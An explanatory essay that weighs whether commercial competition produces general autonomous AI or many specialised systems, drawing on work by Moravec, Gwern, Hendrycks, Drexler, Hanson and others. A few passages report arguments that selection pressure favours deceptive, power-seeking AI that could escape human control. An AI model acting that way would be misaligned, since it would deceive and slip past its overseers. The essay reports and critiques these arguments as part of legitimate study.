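# Does market competition lead to general machine intelligence or to specialised automation?

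## What the question asks

Companies that sell artificial intelligence compete by making their products more capable, and researchers disagree about whether this competition leads to general machine intelligence or to specialised automation. General machine intelligence means a system that can do most of the tasks people are paid for, including tasks nobody built it for. It is more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people define that term in many ways. Specialised automation, also called narrow AI, means many separate systems that each do one task or a few closely related ones.

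Both kinds of product are already on sale. Stockfish, a chess engine, plays better than any human but does nothing else. A player gives it a position, it returns a move, and the player decides whether to use it. A robot vacuum also has one job, but it works alone, using sensors to avoid furniture and stairs while its owner is out. ChatGPT, as OpenAI released it in 2022, could draft a letter, translate it and write a short program, all to a modest standard. It could not post the letter or run the program, and it did nothing until the user sent another message. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, can do as wide a range of tasks and can also work for days by itself. An Anthropic engineer asked it for a prototype operating system. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model started from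 an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and that the result boots on a laptop.

### Generality and autonomy

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, or that someone can quickly adapt it to do. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving its steps. The chess engine is low on both. The vacuum is high only on autonomy, the 2022 chatbot is high only on generality, and the coding agent is high on both.

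Skill at a single task is easy to mistake for generality. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, grades "performance" separately from generality. It puts Stockfish in the narrow column at the top grade, above all humans. The ChatGPT of 2023 is in the general column, but at the lowest grade for an AI system, roughly level with an unskilled person at most tasks. Stockfish could keep improving at chess without getting closer to general machine intelligence.

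The same framework defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so whether a system counts as general depends on that level. The chatbots of 2023 were already general by the standard of an unskilled adult, but no public system was general by the standard of the median skilled adult. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who doubt that even human intelligence is general, sort definitions of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* by whether a system must do a task out of the box or need only be able to learn it. A model that needs a week of further training before it can read X-rays fails the first test but may pass the second. Existing tests also measure generality poorly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that they miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

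Autonomy depends more on the designer. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the operator level, the user plans the work and the system helps on request. At the consultant level, the system plans and carries out long stretches of work and asks the user for advice. Their main claim is that a developer can choose the level separately from the system's capability. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has much more autonomy than a far more capable one that must ask before every action.

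Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has a setting of this kind called "auto mode". As Zvi Mowshowitz described it in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, software watches the model's commands and makes sure a human approves anything too dangerous. Many users had previously been approving every request without much thought. Switching on auto mode changes the model's autonomy without changing the model itself.

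How closely generality and autonomy are linked matters a good deal to the question. Morris and colleagues agree with Feng and colleagues that AGI is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy, but they tie the two more closely. They argue that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, though designers still choose which level to use, and that the higher levels may work well only if a system has some fairly general abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help. If they are right, firms that compete only on autonomy could develop generality as a by-product. But if autonomy is mostly a matter of design, firms could keep increasing it within one narrow task without ever developing generality.

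Some existing systems do separate the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, graded four of them from 0 to 5 on each dimension:

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as a browser | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

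The car scores higher than ChatGPT on autonomy and lower on generality. These scores are judgements, and the systems are old. AlphaGo, for example, gets only a 3 for autonomy, partly because people start and end its games. General machine intelligence would begin at about 4 on the generality scale, where a system can handle most human cognitive domains, and it could have any autonomy score.

The words "tool" and "agent" mark the two ends of the autonomy scale. A tool answers or assists while a person acts, whereas an agent chooses and carries out steps itself. The industry uses the terms more loosely, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent. The companies they quote stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language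 model directs its own process. A growing market for "agents" is weak evidence about generality, since an agent may do only one thing. OpenAI's charter blurs the distinction further by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which combines autonomy and generality in one goal.

### Models and products

A general model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and has many uses. A specialised model is trained or adapted for one field or task. Customers buy products rather than the models themselves. A product combines one or more models with instructions, safeguards, connections to other software and a price.

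A specialised product can run on a general model, as Anthropic's two top products show. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered the same underlying model to a small group of approved users as Claude Mythos 5. Fable had safeguards that passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos. Five months later, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the new Mythos as meant for specialised applications in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and also quoted Anthropic saying that it and the new Fable were one model.

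Autonomy, too, comes partly from the product. Amazon, which resells Fable 5, advertised that the model can work for days "in an agent harness like Claude Code". A harness is the software around a model that lets it open files, run commands and check the results. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write more generally that one model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. So the number of narrow products on the market is very little evidence of whether the models underneath are narrow, since a contract checker for lawyers and a note-taker for doctors could run on the same model.

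Four terms cover most of the economics. *Training* is adjusting a model's internal numbers until it does well on its training data. A developer pays for this before the first sale and can spread the cost over every later customer. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a general model to a particular use. *Distillation* is training a smaller, cheaper model to copy what a larger one does. *Running cost*, or inference cost, is the cost of each use of a trained model.

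Customers pay for a model's running cost through a price per token, which is a chunk of text. According to Mediasat, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a job in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $24. That is a small price for work that would take a programmer a week, but far too much for sorting one email, for which the buyer may need only a small model that does nothing else.

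Fine-tuning and distillation make general and specialised models harder to tell apart. Fine-tuning a general model produces a specialised one, which is one reason people with opposite views can each see their prediction coming true in the same market. Distillation can also shorten a firm's lead. If copying is easy, the firm that paid to train the best general model has less time to earn its money back. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and use them to train competing models, and Fable 5 redirects to the weaker Opus requests that look like such attempts.

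### What firms and states compete for

"Competition" here covers at least four contests: those for customers, investment and staff, and the one between states. They may not all lead to the same result.

Customers pay for work done, which can mean one task done better. Robot vacuums are the clearest example. The market-research firm IDC (2025) reported that buyers in 2025 valued navigation, obstacle recognition and docks that empty the machine. Chinese brands took the top five places through quick product cycles and aggressive pricing. More than two decades of rivalry have made these machines much better at working alone but hardly more general, although some now mop. Coding products show the same pressure towards autonomy, but they are built on general models. The *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026) recorded that Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each extended how long their coding agents could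 run unattended in a single week of August 2026. Each also added a prompt for controlling what the agent may do, so they were competing on restraint as well.

Because investors pay for what a company may become, someone who sees a small chance of a system that does most paid work can justify investing a very large sum, even if today's customers want something more modest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion. But investors also funded firms with narrower products. Anysphere, which sells the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion, and Gamma, whose product makes presentations, reached a valuation of $2.1 billion.

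Competition for staff can move knowledge from specialist firms to companies with broader aims, even when the specialists are right about what customers want. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding software, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology.

Unlike customers, a government may fear falling behind a rival state, and so may pay for AI capability before there is a market for it or limit who can use it. China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies in March 2025, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In the United States, Anthropic first deployed Mythos 5 to cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through a programme it runs in collaboration with the government.

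### Four answers

**Competition leads to autonomous general systems.** Each added ability wins more customers and each human step removed saves wages, so competing firms end up with systems that do most work on their own. Evidence for this view would include buyers paying a premium for one system that handles whole jobs, and unattended work spreading well beyond programming. The view would be weakened if buyers stopped paying for extra breadth or kept a person approving each step long after errors had become rare.

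**Competition leads to specialised systems.** Goldfeder and colleagues treat competition as a selection process that eliminates models that are too costly or too inaccurate in the domains that matter, in favour of better-matched ones. This view would gain support if specialised models kept a lead in accuracy or cost for years, and would be undermined if general models overtook them without training for the task. Anthropic has reported that Mythos-class models did this, beating dedicated protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. But this is a single result, on what the company calls the simplest viral trait to predict in that setting.

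**Competition leads to general models behind specialised products.** A few firms train the models, and many others use them to build products that each serve one trade. If this is right, most specialised products will share a handful of underlying models. It would be wrong if product companies went back to training their own models from scratch, or if customers dropped the specialised products and gave the work directly to a general agent.

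**Firms and states choose the direction.** Competition leaves enough room that managers, investors and governments decide what gets built. The best evidence would be firms with the same customers and costs that build quite different things and survive, or a law or purchasing rule that visibly changes what an industry builds. If firms that try something different keep losing customers and returning to what their competitors build, they had little choice about what to build.

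### The position in December 2026

The leading products are general models that increasingly work as agents. NDTV Profit describes Fable 5.2 as able to work independently for hours or days while coordinating other agents. Adoption has lagged behind ability. Stanford HAI found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but agent use was below 10% in nearly all business functions.

Many buyers send routine work to cheaper models, and suppliers help them do it. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although Mediasat notes that Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every test Anthropic ran. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let developers give a whole job to one of its smaller models, Sonnet or Haiku, which consults Opus on key decisions. Sonnet and Haiku are general models too, so switching to them isn't a move towards specialised automation. Buyers save on running costs and keep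 most of the range of abilities.

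## The case that competition leads to autonomous general systems

In the 1990s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that the market would make robots steadily more general. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes a machine that would do for physical chores what the personal computer does for data. Its owner would load one program to clean the bathroom and another to weed the lawn. Moravec expected factories to buy these "universal robots" first, between about 2000 and 2010, because they would be cheaper and more versatile than the robots they replaced. He expected households to buy them later, as prices fell.

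Moravec set out a business plan for developing general-purpose robots in *Rise of the Robots* (1999). Small companies had already built mobile robots that could cross a factory without following a wire in the floor, but a specialist had to program every route, and most buyers lost interest once they learned what that cost. Moravec planned to sell a "navigation head" the size of a basketball, with cameras and general mapping software, which would fit onto existing forklifts and floor scrubbers. The income would help fund a home robot vacuum priced at about $1,000. Its success would attract competitors and investment, and vacuums would give way to cleaning robots with arms for dusting and picking things up. Each new use would enlarge the market and help fund the next ability. Perhaps by 2010, this would produce a universal robot with the mind of a lizard, able to run a program for almost any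 simple chore.

The rest of the forecast depended on hardware. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the image processing in a human retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's circuitry, so he estimated that matching a whole brain would take roughly 100 million MIPS. He expected robots with human intellect by 2040. Competition would lead somebody to use the cheaper computing. On the panel *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that a company that improves one process even slightly will grow at a rival's expense.

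Cheap computing and robot vacuums arrived, but the arms did not follow. Moravec's (2000) slides for *Robots* had already moved the expected date of the universal robot to about 2020. Scientific American's 2008 update of *Rise of the Robots* kept "perhaps by 2010" but raised the computing power of the lizard-like mind from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS. By then Moravec's own company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen robots, which pulled loads along routes that a person had shown them. His chain of products depends on each new ability earning back its cost, but an arm that picks up socks is expensive, and a rival can win the same customer with a better dock.

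### Why a tool might become an agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar case about autonomy in software. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that even a very capable AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. Karnofsky thought people could get most of the benefit without letting the machine act, since programmers can separate working out the best action from carrying it out. Gwern replies that users of agents will outcompete users of tools, for two reasons.

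The first is that a person slows the machine down. Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the slowest part of a process. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the software's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, this can never exceed 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a system that trades shares, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

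By the same arithmetic, human checking takes up a larger share of the job as the software improves. If a job takes an hour of computing and an hour of human checking, dropping the check would make it twice as fast. If the software then becomes ten times faster, the job takes 66 minutes, 60 of them spent on checking, and dropping the check would make it eleven times faster. A buyer might then accept an agent that does somewhat worse work than the person did. So a firm that keeps improving the tools it sells also increases the incentive to turn them into agents.

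People can also add errors to a program's work. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

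Chess and share trading suit this argument unusually well because both produce a clear score, speed matters a great deal in trading, and losing a game of chess does very little harm. In a hospital, the harm of giving one patient the wrong drug outweighs the benefit of saving ten minutes on a prescription. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, but he thinks the pressure to adopt will always be there. His view is plausible wherever checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and that has to be worked out for each job.

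Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model must find the point on a line where the answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand examples if they are scattered at random, but only about ten if it can halve the remaining stretch each time by choosing the midpoint as its next example. On simple problems of this kind, choosing examples reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

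Gwern argues that systems benefit from choosing their own actions at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute before answering. During training, one algorithm can select the most useful examples, and another can search for a better network design. A system can also run experiments in the world and learn from the results. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, exploring positions that no human game contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so an agent with enough data to learn when not to act should never do worse than a tool.

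This second claim supports autonomous products less than it seems to. Gwern counts almost any choice inside a computation as an action, including those made by the attention mechanism that nearly every modern chatbot uses to weigh the words in its input. A chatbot can make millions of such choices while a person still approves everything it does in the outside world. A developer could also train a model by letting it act freely in a simulator and then sell it as a tool. Self-play, his clearest example of how acting can improve a system, made AlphaGo better only at Go.

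### Is the direction already fixed?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Gwern and argue that companies cannot choose between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them, because somebody will build the agents anyway. They have a commercial interest in this view. Their company, Mechanize, sells simulated work tasks that AI developers use to train models to automate jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

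Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues conclude that each invention becomes possible once certain earlier ones exist, and that someone then makes it fairly soon. They think large language models fit the pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

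They find the same convergence between whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, money, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. The authors infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

These cases suggest only that somebody will usually make an invention soon after it becomes possible. They can't show that today's methods can produce a machine able to do most paid work, or that such a machine would be profitable. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out what people could have built but didn't, and what they built but couldn't sell. For example, several companies made Moravec's factory robots, which worked as promised but had hardly any market.

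The convergence between societies is also only approximate. Barnett and colleagues note that scribes wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China. Writing may have been inevitable, but the material depended on what was available. Perhaps automation is inevitable in the same way, and whether it comes as one general system or ten thousand specialised ones will depend on costs that we can't learn from history.

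Barnett and colleagues also cite failed bans. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, but Protestantism still spread. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. The paper also discusses two apparent counterexamples. It argues that governments could hold back nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams generate electricity at a similar price. Human cloning is a more genuine exception, but Barnett and colleagues think it is too early to learn much from it because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

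The explanation of nuclear power weakens the argument's own conclusion. If societies can do without a technology when a substitute works nearly as well, then general machine intelligence is inevitable only if it has no good substitute. A large collection of specialised systems is the obvious candidate. Similarly, a capable tool whose user approves its important steps might substitute for a fully autonomous agent. Whether either is good enough depends on its price and performance, so the historical examples do not settle the question.

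### From cleaning one room to doing most jobs

Barnett and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on history. A company that wants to sell room-cleaning technology could give cleaners a better vacuum or a robotic arm, but every room would still need a person in it. Or it could build a humanoid robot that cleans the whole room alone. A factory could make a thousand of these robots, and they could clean a thousand rooms at once with no human cleaners. Barnett and colleagues say the same logic applies to virtually every job.

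The example is a good argument for autonomy, since the saving comes from no longer needing a person in the room. The saving doesn't require generality, because a machine that could only clean rooms would save just as much labour, and it needn't look like a person. If other companies then built an autonomous machine for each of the other jobs, they could achieve full automation without general machine intelligence.

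There is some pressure towards breadth within a job. Cleaning a hotel room involves vacuuming, making the bed, replacing the soap and noticing that the tap drips. If a robot only vacuums, the hotel still has to pay someone to visit every room. Amdahl's law applies again, with the tasks the machine can't do taking the place of the human check. The hotel gets the full saving only when machines do every task, so a robot that does one more task may be worth much more than one that vacuums slightly better. But this pressure doesn't extend beyond the job, because the hotel gains nothing if its cleaning robot can also prepare a tax return.

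The argument for a system that does most jobs also depends on the premise that one system can cover many kinds of work more cheaply than many separate systems could. Gwern's essay quotes a version of this premise from *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each. Before such a project was finished, some tasks would have changed and new ones would have appeared. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would avoid this problem.

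A simple comparison shows what the premise requires. Suppose there are *n* tasks worth automating and a specialised system costs *F*, on average, to build and keep up to date. One general system costs *G* to build and maintain, plus an extra running cost *D* because it is larger than each job needs. The general system is cheaper when

*G* + *D* < *n* × *F*.

Bostrom argues that *n* is enormous and that *F* stays high because work keeps changing. The main uncertainty is how spending is distributed across tasks. If a few hundred very common tasks account for most of what employers would pay to automate, specialised systems could take most of the market and leave the rare tasks to people. A general system does better if much of the value lies in many small, changing tasks, each worth too little to repay the cost of its own software. Even a cheap general system won't replace anyone if it does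 each task badly.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, compares competition between AI systems to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers offer different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

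Hendrycks expects AI systems to gain autonomy as people come to trust them. A company's staff might check an AI's adverts carefully at first. After a year with little to correct, they would stop checking and ask for a whole marketing campaign, and later they might give the system a bank account or the power to hire. Competitors would have to do the same. In TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a shorter version of the argument for the public, Hendrycks writes that companies that resist "don't stand a chance".

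The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how selection changes a trait. When copies closely resemble their originals, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each variant leaves, and a bar marks an average. Take two equally common products, one that works unattended for eight hours and one that does so for a single hour. The average is 4.5 hours. If buyers take up the first three times as often, the average in the next generation is 6.25. If they prefer the product that stops to ask, the average falls. The equation holds in both cases. It takes the buyers' preferences as given, and those preferences are exactly what people disagree about.

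The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He wanted Hendrycks to build a formal model that included the people who choose the systems, since they will keep and recommend the AIs that please them. In response to Hendrycks's more alarming claim, that selection will favour deceptive and power-seeking AIs, Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

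The philosophers Boudry and Friederich also responded to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Maarten Boudry compares AI development to animal breeding, because people decide which systems to copy and have mostly favoured helpful and obedient ones. The researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think the comparison is too reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Boudry answers that developers have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades without making them harder to control.

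That selection didn't make chess programs more general either. Boudry thinks AI is less likely to converge on one type when many buyers have different tastes, just as many breeders produced many kinds of dog. Hendrycks agrees with much of this in his own paper. He expects users to fine-tune a generic model for their own needs, and compares a group of AI agents to an army, which does better with nurses and technicians than with warriors alone. His argument is a reason to expect autonomous systems, but it is compatible with a market full of specialised systems.

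### The intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different account of where general ability comes from. He separates intelligence from agency by comparing intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than a champion strongwoman, but with a forklift he can lift more than she can. The forklift supplies the strength, and he decides where to take the load.

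Barak sees GPT models as forklifts for thinking. Their developers use most of the computing power to train them to predict how text continues. Many problems can take this form, such as predicting the next physics paper from a year of earlier ones. A model that did this well would be extremely intelligent, and general too, but it would have no goals of its own. Fine-tuning or a suitable prompt can then turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. In the discussion below the post, Barak gave the example of a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, and attributed 99.9% of its computing to the predictor. Training on this scale takes an enormous number of small steps, and he argued that a model couldn't take that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

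If Barak is right, Gwern's second claim is much weaker, at least for the language models of 2023. They became capable by predicting text that people had already written, with little opportunity to choose their own experiments. But the predictor's share of the computing is an imperfect measure, because a small amount of training in how to act may determine whether a model can finish a job at all. AlphaGo, for example, needed self-play to become better than the humans whose games it had learned from. Developers have also used reinforcement learning much more since 2023, so the predictor's share has probably fallen.

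The best answer to Barak accepts his main point, that nearly all the cost is in the predictor. If so, turning the predictor into an agent is cheap, which strengthens Gwern's first claim. A company that already has a general predictor can sell autonomy for a small additional investment, as makers of coding agents have done, and its rivals can do the same. One reader made this reply under Barak's post. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise say that AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them (*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Barak doesn't dispute that such agents are useful. He expects AIs to drive cars, write code and make trades, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

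This version is stronger than Moravec's because it doesn't depend on a vacuum cleaner acquiring one new skill after another. Training on broad data produces the generality first, and competition then adds the autonomy. It still depends on Bostrom's premise about cost, since customers could instead use the same predictor only to train small specialists. Barak also points out that many agents can share one forklift, so he thinks a world of many agents with competing aims is more likely than one dominated by a single system.

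## The case that competition leads to specialised systems

A company that wants its manual translated into Japanese doesn't need a translator that can also design a bridge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) built a theory of advanced AI around this kind of demand. Drexler was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom studied the risks of a single, very capable agent with goals of its own. Drexler instead expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and computing power. Together they would eventually cover everything people can do, so he called the theory "comprehensive AI services".

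His main example is a superb translation service, which might need to know more psychology, history and chemistry than any one person, since texts deal with all of these. It would still only translate, so its wide knowledge wouldn't make it general. In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, compares the theory to the history of physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could do better by building the car, the crane and the gun separately.

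Drexler accepts agents as one product among many, and expects machines to take over decisions where speed matters, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. The services he describes could therefore have a great deal of autonomy, as long as each has a limited task.

### Automating AI development without a general agent

AI developers usually create new services by training a system, then selling copies that learn nothing further. This separates learning from working, whereas people do both with the same brain. Customers need only the copies, so developers can serve them without building a machine that improves itself as it works.

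Drexler applies the same separation to AI research. If AI keeps advancing, it will eventually speed up every task that people do. AI research consists of such tasks, so AI will speed it up too, one task at a time. By 2017, researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. None of these programs needed to be general, because someone who designs a chip for training AI doesn't also need to write the tests for the finished model.

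Progress could then build on itself, even very quickly, with each generation of tools helping to build the next and no system rewriting itself. The blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that Drexler had removed the "self-" from self-improvement, as he had from self-replication in his later work on nanotechnology, which replaced self-copying machines with tiny factories.

### What a general agent would add

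Drexler thinks a general agent would add little once these services exist. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. A general agent could learn the job and do it, but the hospital could also get its schedule by describing the job to a development service, which would ask questions, build and test a scheduler, and improve it after complaints.

Drexler makes part of this true by definition. He treats the "comprehensive" in his theory as equivalent to the "general" in AGI, so if an agent could do something the services couldn't, the services wouldn't be comprehensive yet. This definition doesn't establish whether a collection of services would be as good or as cheap as one system, but he has several reasons for thinking it would.

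One argument for specialisation is that most knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. A chemical company employs organic chemists and financial managers, and would gain little by merging their daily work. Their manager needs to know something about both jobs, but only a small part of what either specialist knows. People also learn slowly, so companies have to train specialists in parallel. Drexler thinks similar considerations apply to machines, but the analogy is weaker because one training run can cover both chemistry and finance, and the developer can copy the result as many times as needed.

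His argument about testing is better. Engineers can test a component separately, reuse it in another product and replace it when it fails. They can also use independent systems to criticise each other's work. A hospital could run its scheduler on last year's bookings and compare the results with what happened. A system that might do anything would be much harder to test. Putting all the abilities inside one agent would only hide the complexity, since the agent would still have to do the same work internally.

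Drexler adds that optimisation tends to remove whatever a task doesn't need. If developers reward a translation system for accuracy and low running cost, any computing it does for other purposes counts against it. This is a good reason to expect efficient products, but it assumes that the developer can foresee what the task will need. For example, a customer-service system that handles only refunds may be cheap to run, but it can't help a customer who asks about a broken battery.

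Drexler concludes that economic and military competition don't by themselves create a need for general agents. He still expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it, because many people dream of building AGI and advanced services would make the work easier. His prediction about competition for customers could therefore be right even if general agents appear. Alexander doubts even that prediction because, like Gwern, he expects agents' greater effectiveness to eventually create pressure to build them.

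### Lumpy tasks and small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, connects Drexler's theory to the economics of firms in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Something is "lumpy" if it comes in large pieces that are hard to divide. Innovation is lumpy when a few big discoveries bring most of the progress. A service is lumpy when it covers a large set of tasks that separate services would do much less efficiently.

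Hanson had long argued that single innovations are rarely large enough for one small AI project to suddenly overtake everyone else. Suppose a system becomes twice as good through a hundred improvements of about 0.7% each. A firm that keeps one of them secret is only 0.7% ahead, and its rivals can probably make up the difference with discoveries of their own. If a single discovery doubled performance instead, the firm that made it could take most of the market before anyone caught up. Small innovations therefore leave room for many suppliers, unless one firm can gather far more of them than anyone else.

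However, many suppliers can all sell the same kind of system. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both sell general models. Whether products are narrow depends more on how lumpy the tasks are than on the number of suppliers, and lumpiness is the main subject of Hanson's post.

Drexler's critics think that many tasks are hard to divide among specialised services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) gave the example of writing that essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be cheaper to build them once, in one system. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, made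 a similar argument from deep learning, where training one network to do a whole task has tended to work better than having people design the intermediate steps. Shah agreed that services would come first, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Hanson replies that Marx and Engels made a similar mistake when they expected capitalism to end with a few huge firms running everything. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms wouldn't grow that large. Economists explain the size of firms partly by what they choose to make and what they choose to buy. A firm tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions or can't easily specify in a contract, and it buys the rest because smaller suppliers are usually more efficient. Hanson expects large AI systems to need a lot of internal structure for similar reasons,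 and he accuses the critics of ignoring the history of software.

The comparison is useful because it draws attention to how much information one task must pass to the next. A laboratory can send a doctor a blood count as a few numbers, so a separate service can do the counting. An essay-writer needs nearly everything the reader of the sources has learned, so splitting the reading from the writing saves much less effort. The need to share so much information could make a service as broad as a profession, but it gives no reason for one system to cover the whole economy. Ngo's point about shared faculties is the stronger argument for such a system, because a lawyer and an engineer both need to read, plan and notice mistakes.

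### Why limited resources might favour specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think specialisation follows from limited resources. They draw a comparison with ecology, where a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the best combination for any one. They apply the same reasoning to firms, and then to AI. A system that must cover unrelated tasks has less capacity for each, so a rival that concentrates on one task should be able to improve more at it.

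The ecological comparison is only partly convincing. Rats and crows do very well as generalists, and software can adapt to a task in ways an animal's body can't. A general model can run different parts of itself for different inputs, and its owner can store thousands of specialised versions and load one when a customer needs it. These options require memory and money, but they make the trade-off less severe for software than for animals.

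Some models send each piece of input to a few specialised parts, known as experts. Goldfeder and colleagues regard such designs as evidence for their view. Drexler describes a translation model from 2017 that had thousands of experts. A managing component chose several for each fragment of a sentence, and during training the experts came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning those roles. Specialisation was clearly useful inside the model, but a customer would still have had one translation system. A very general product could likewise contain efficient, specialised parts.

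AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is their best example of a separate specialist. Its training data and network design were chosen for that problem, and it set a new standard of accuracy. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match it without containing a specialist system. They accept the "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on human expertise, but while they expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, they think a system that works only on proteins will still have an advantage. Tests are needed to show whether specialists keep their lead.

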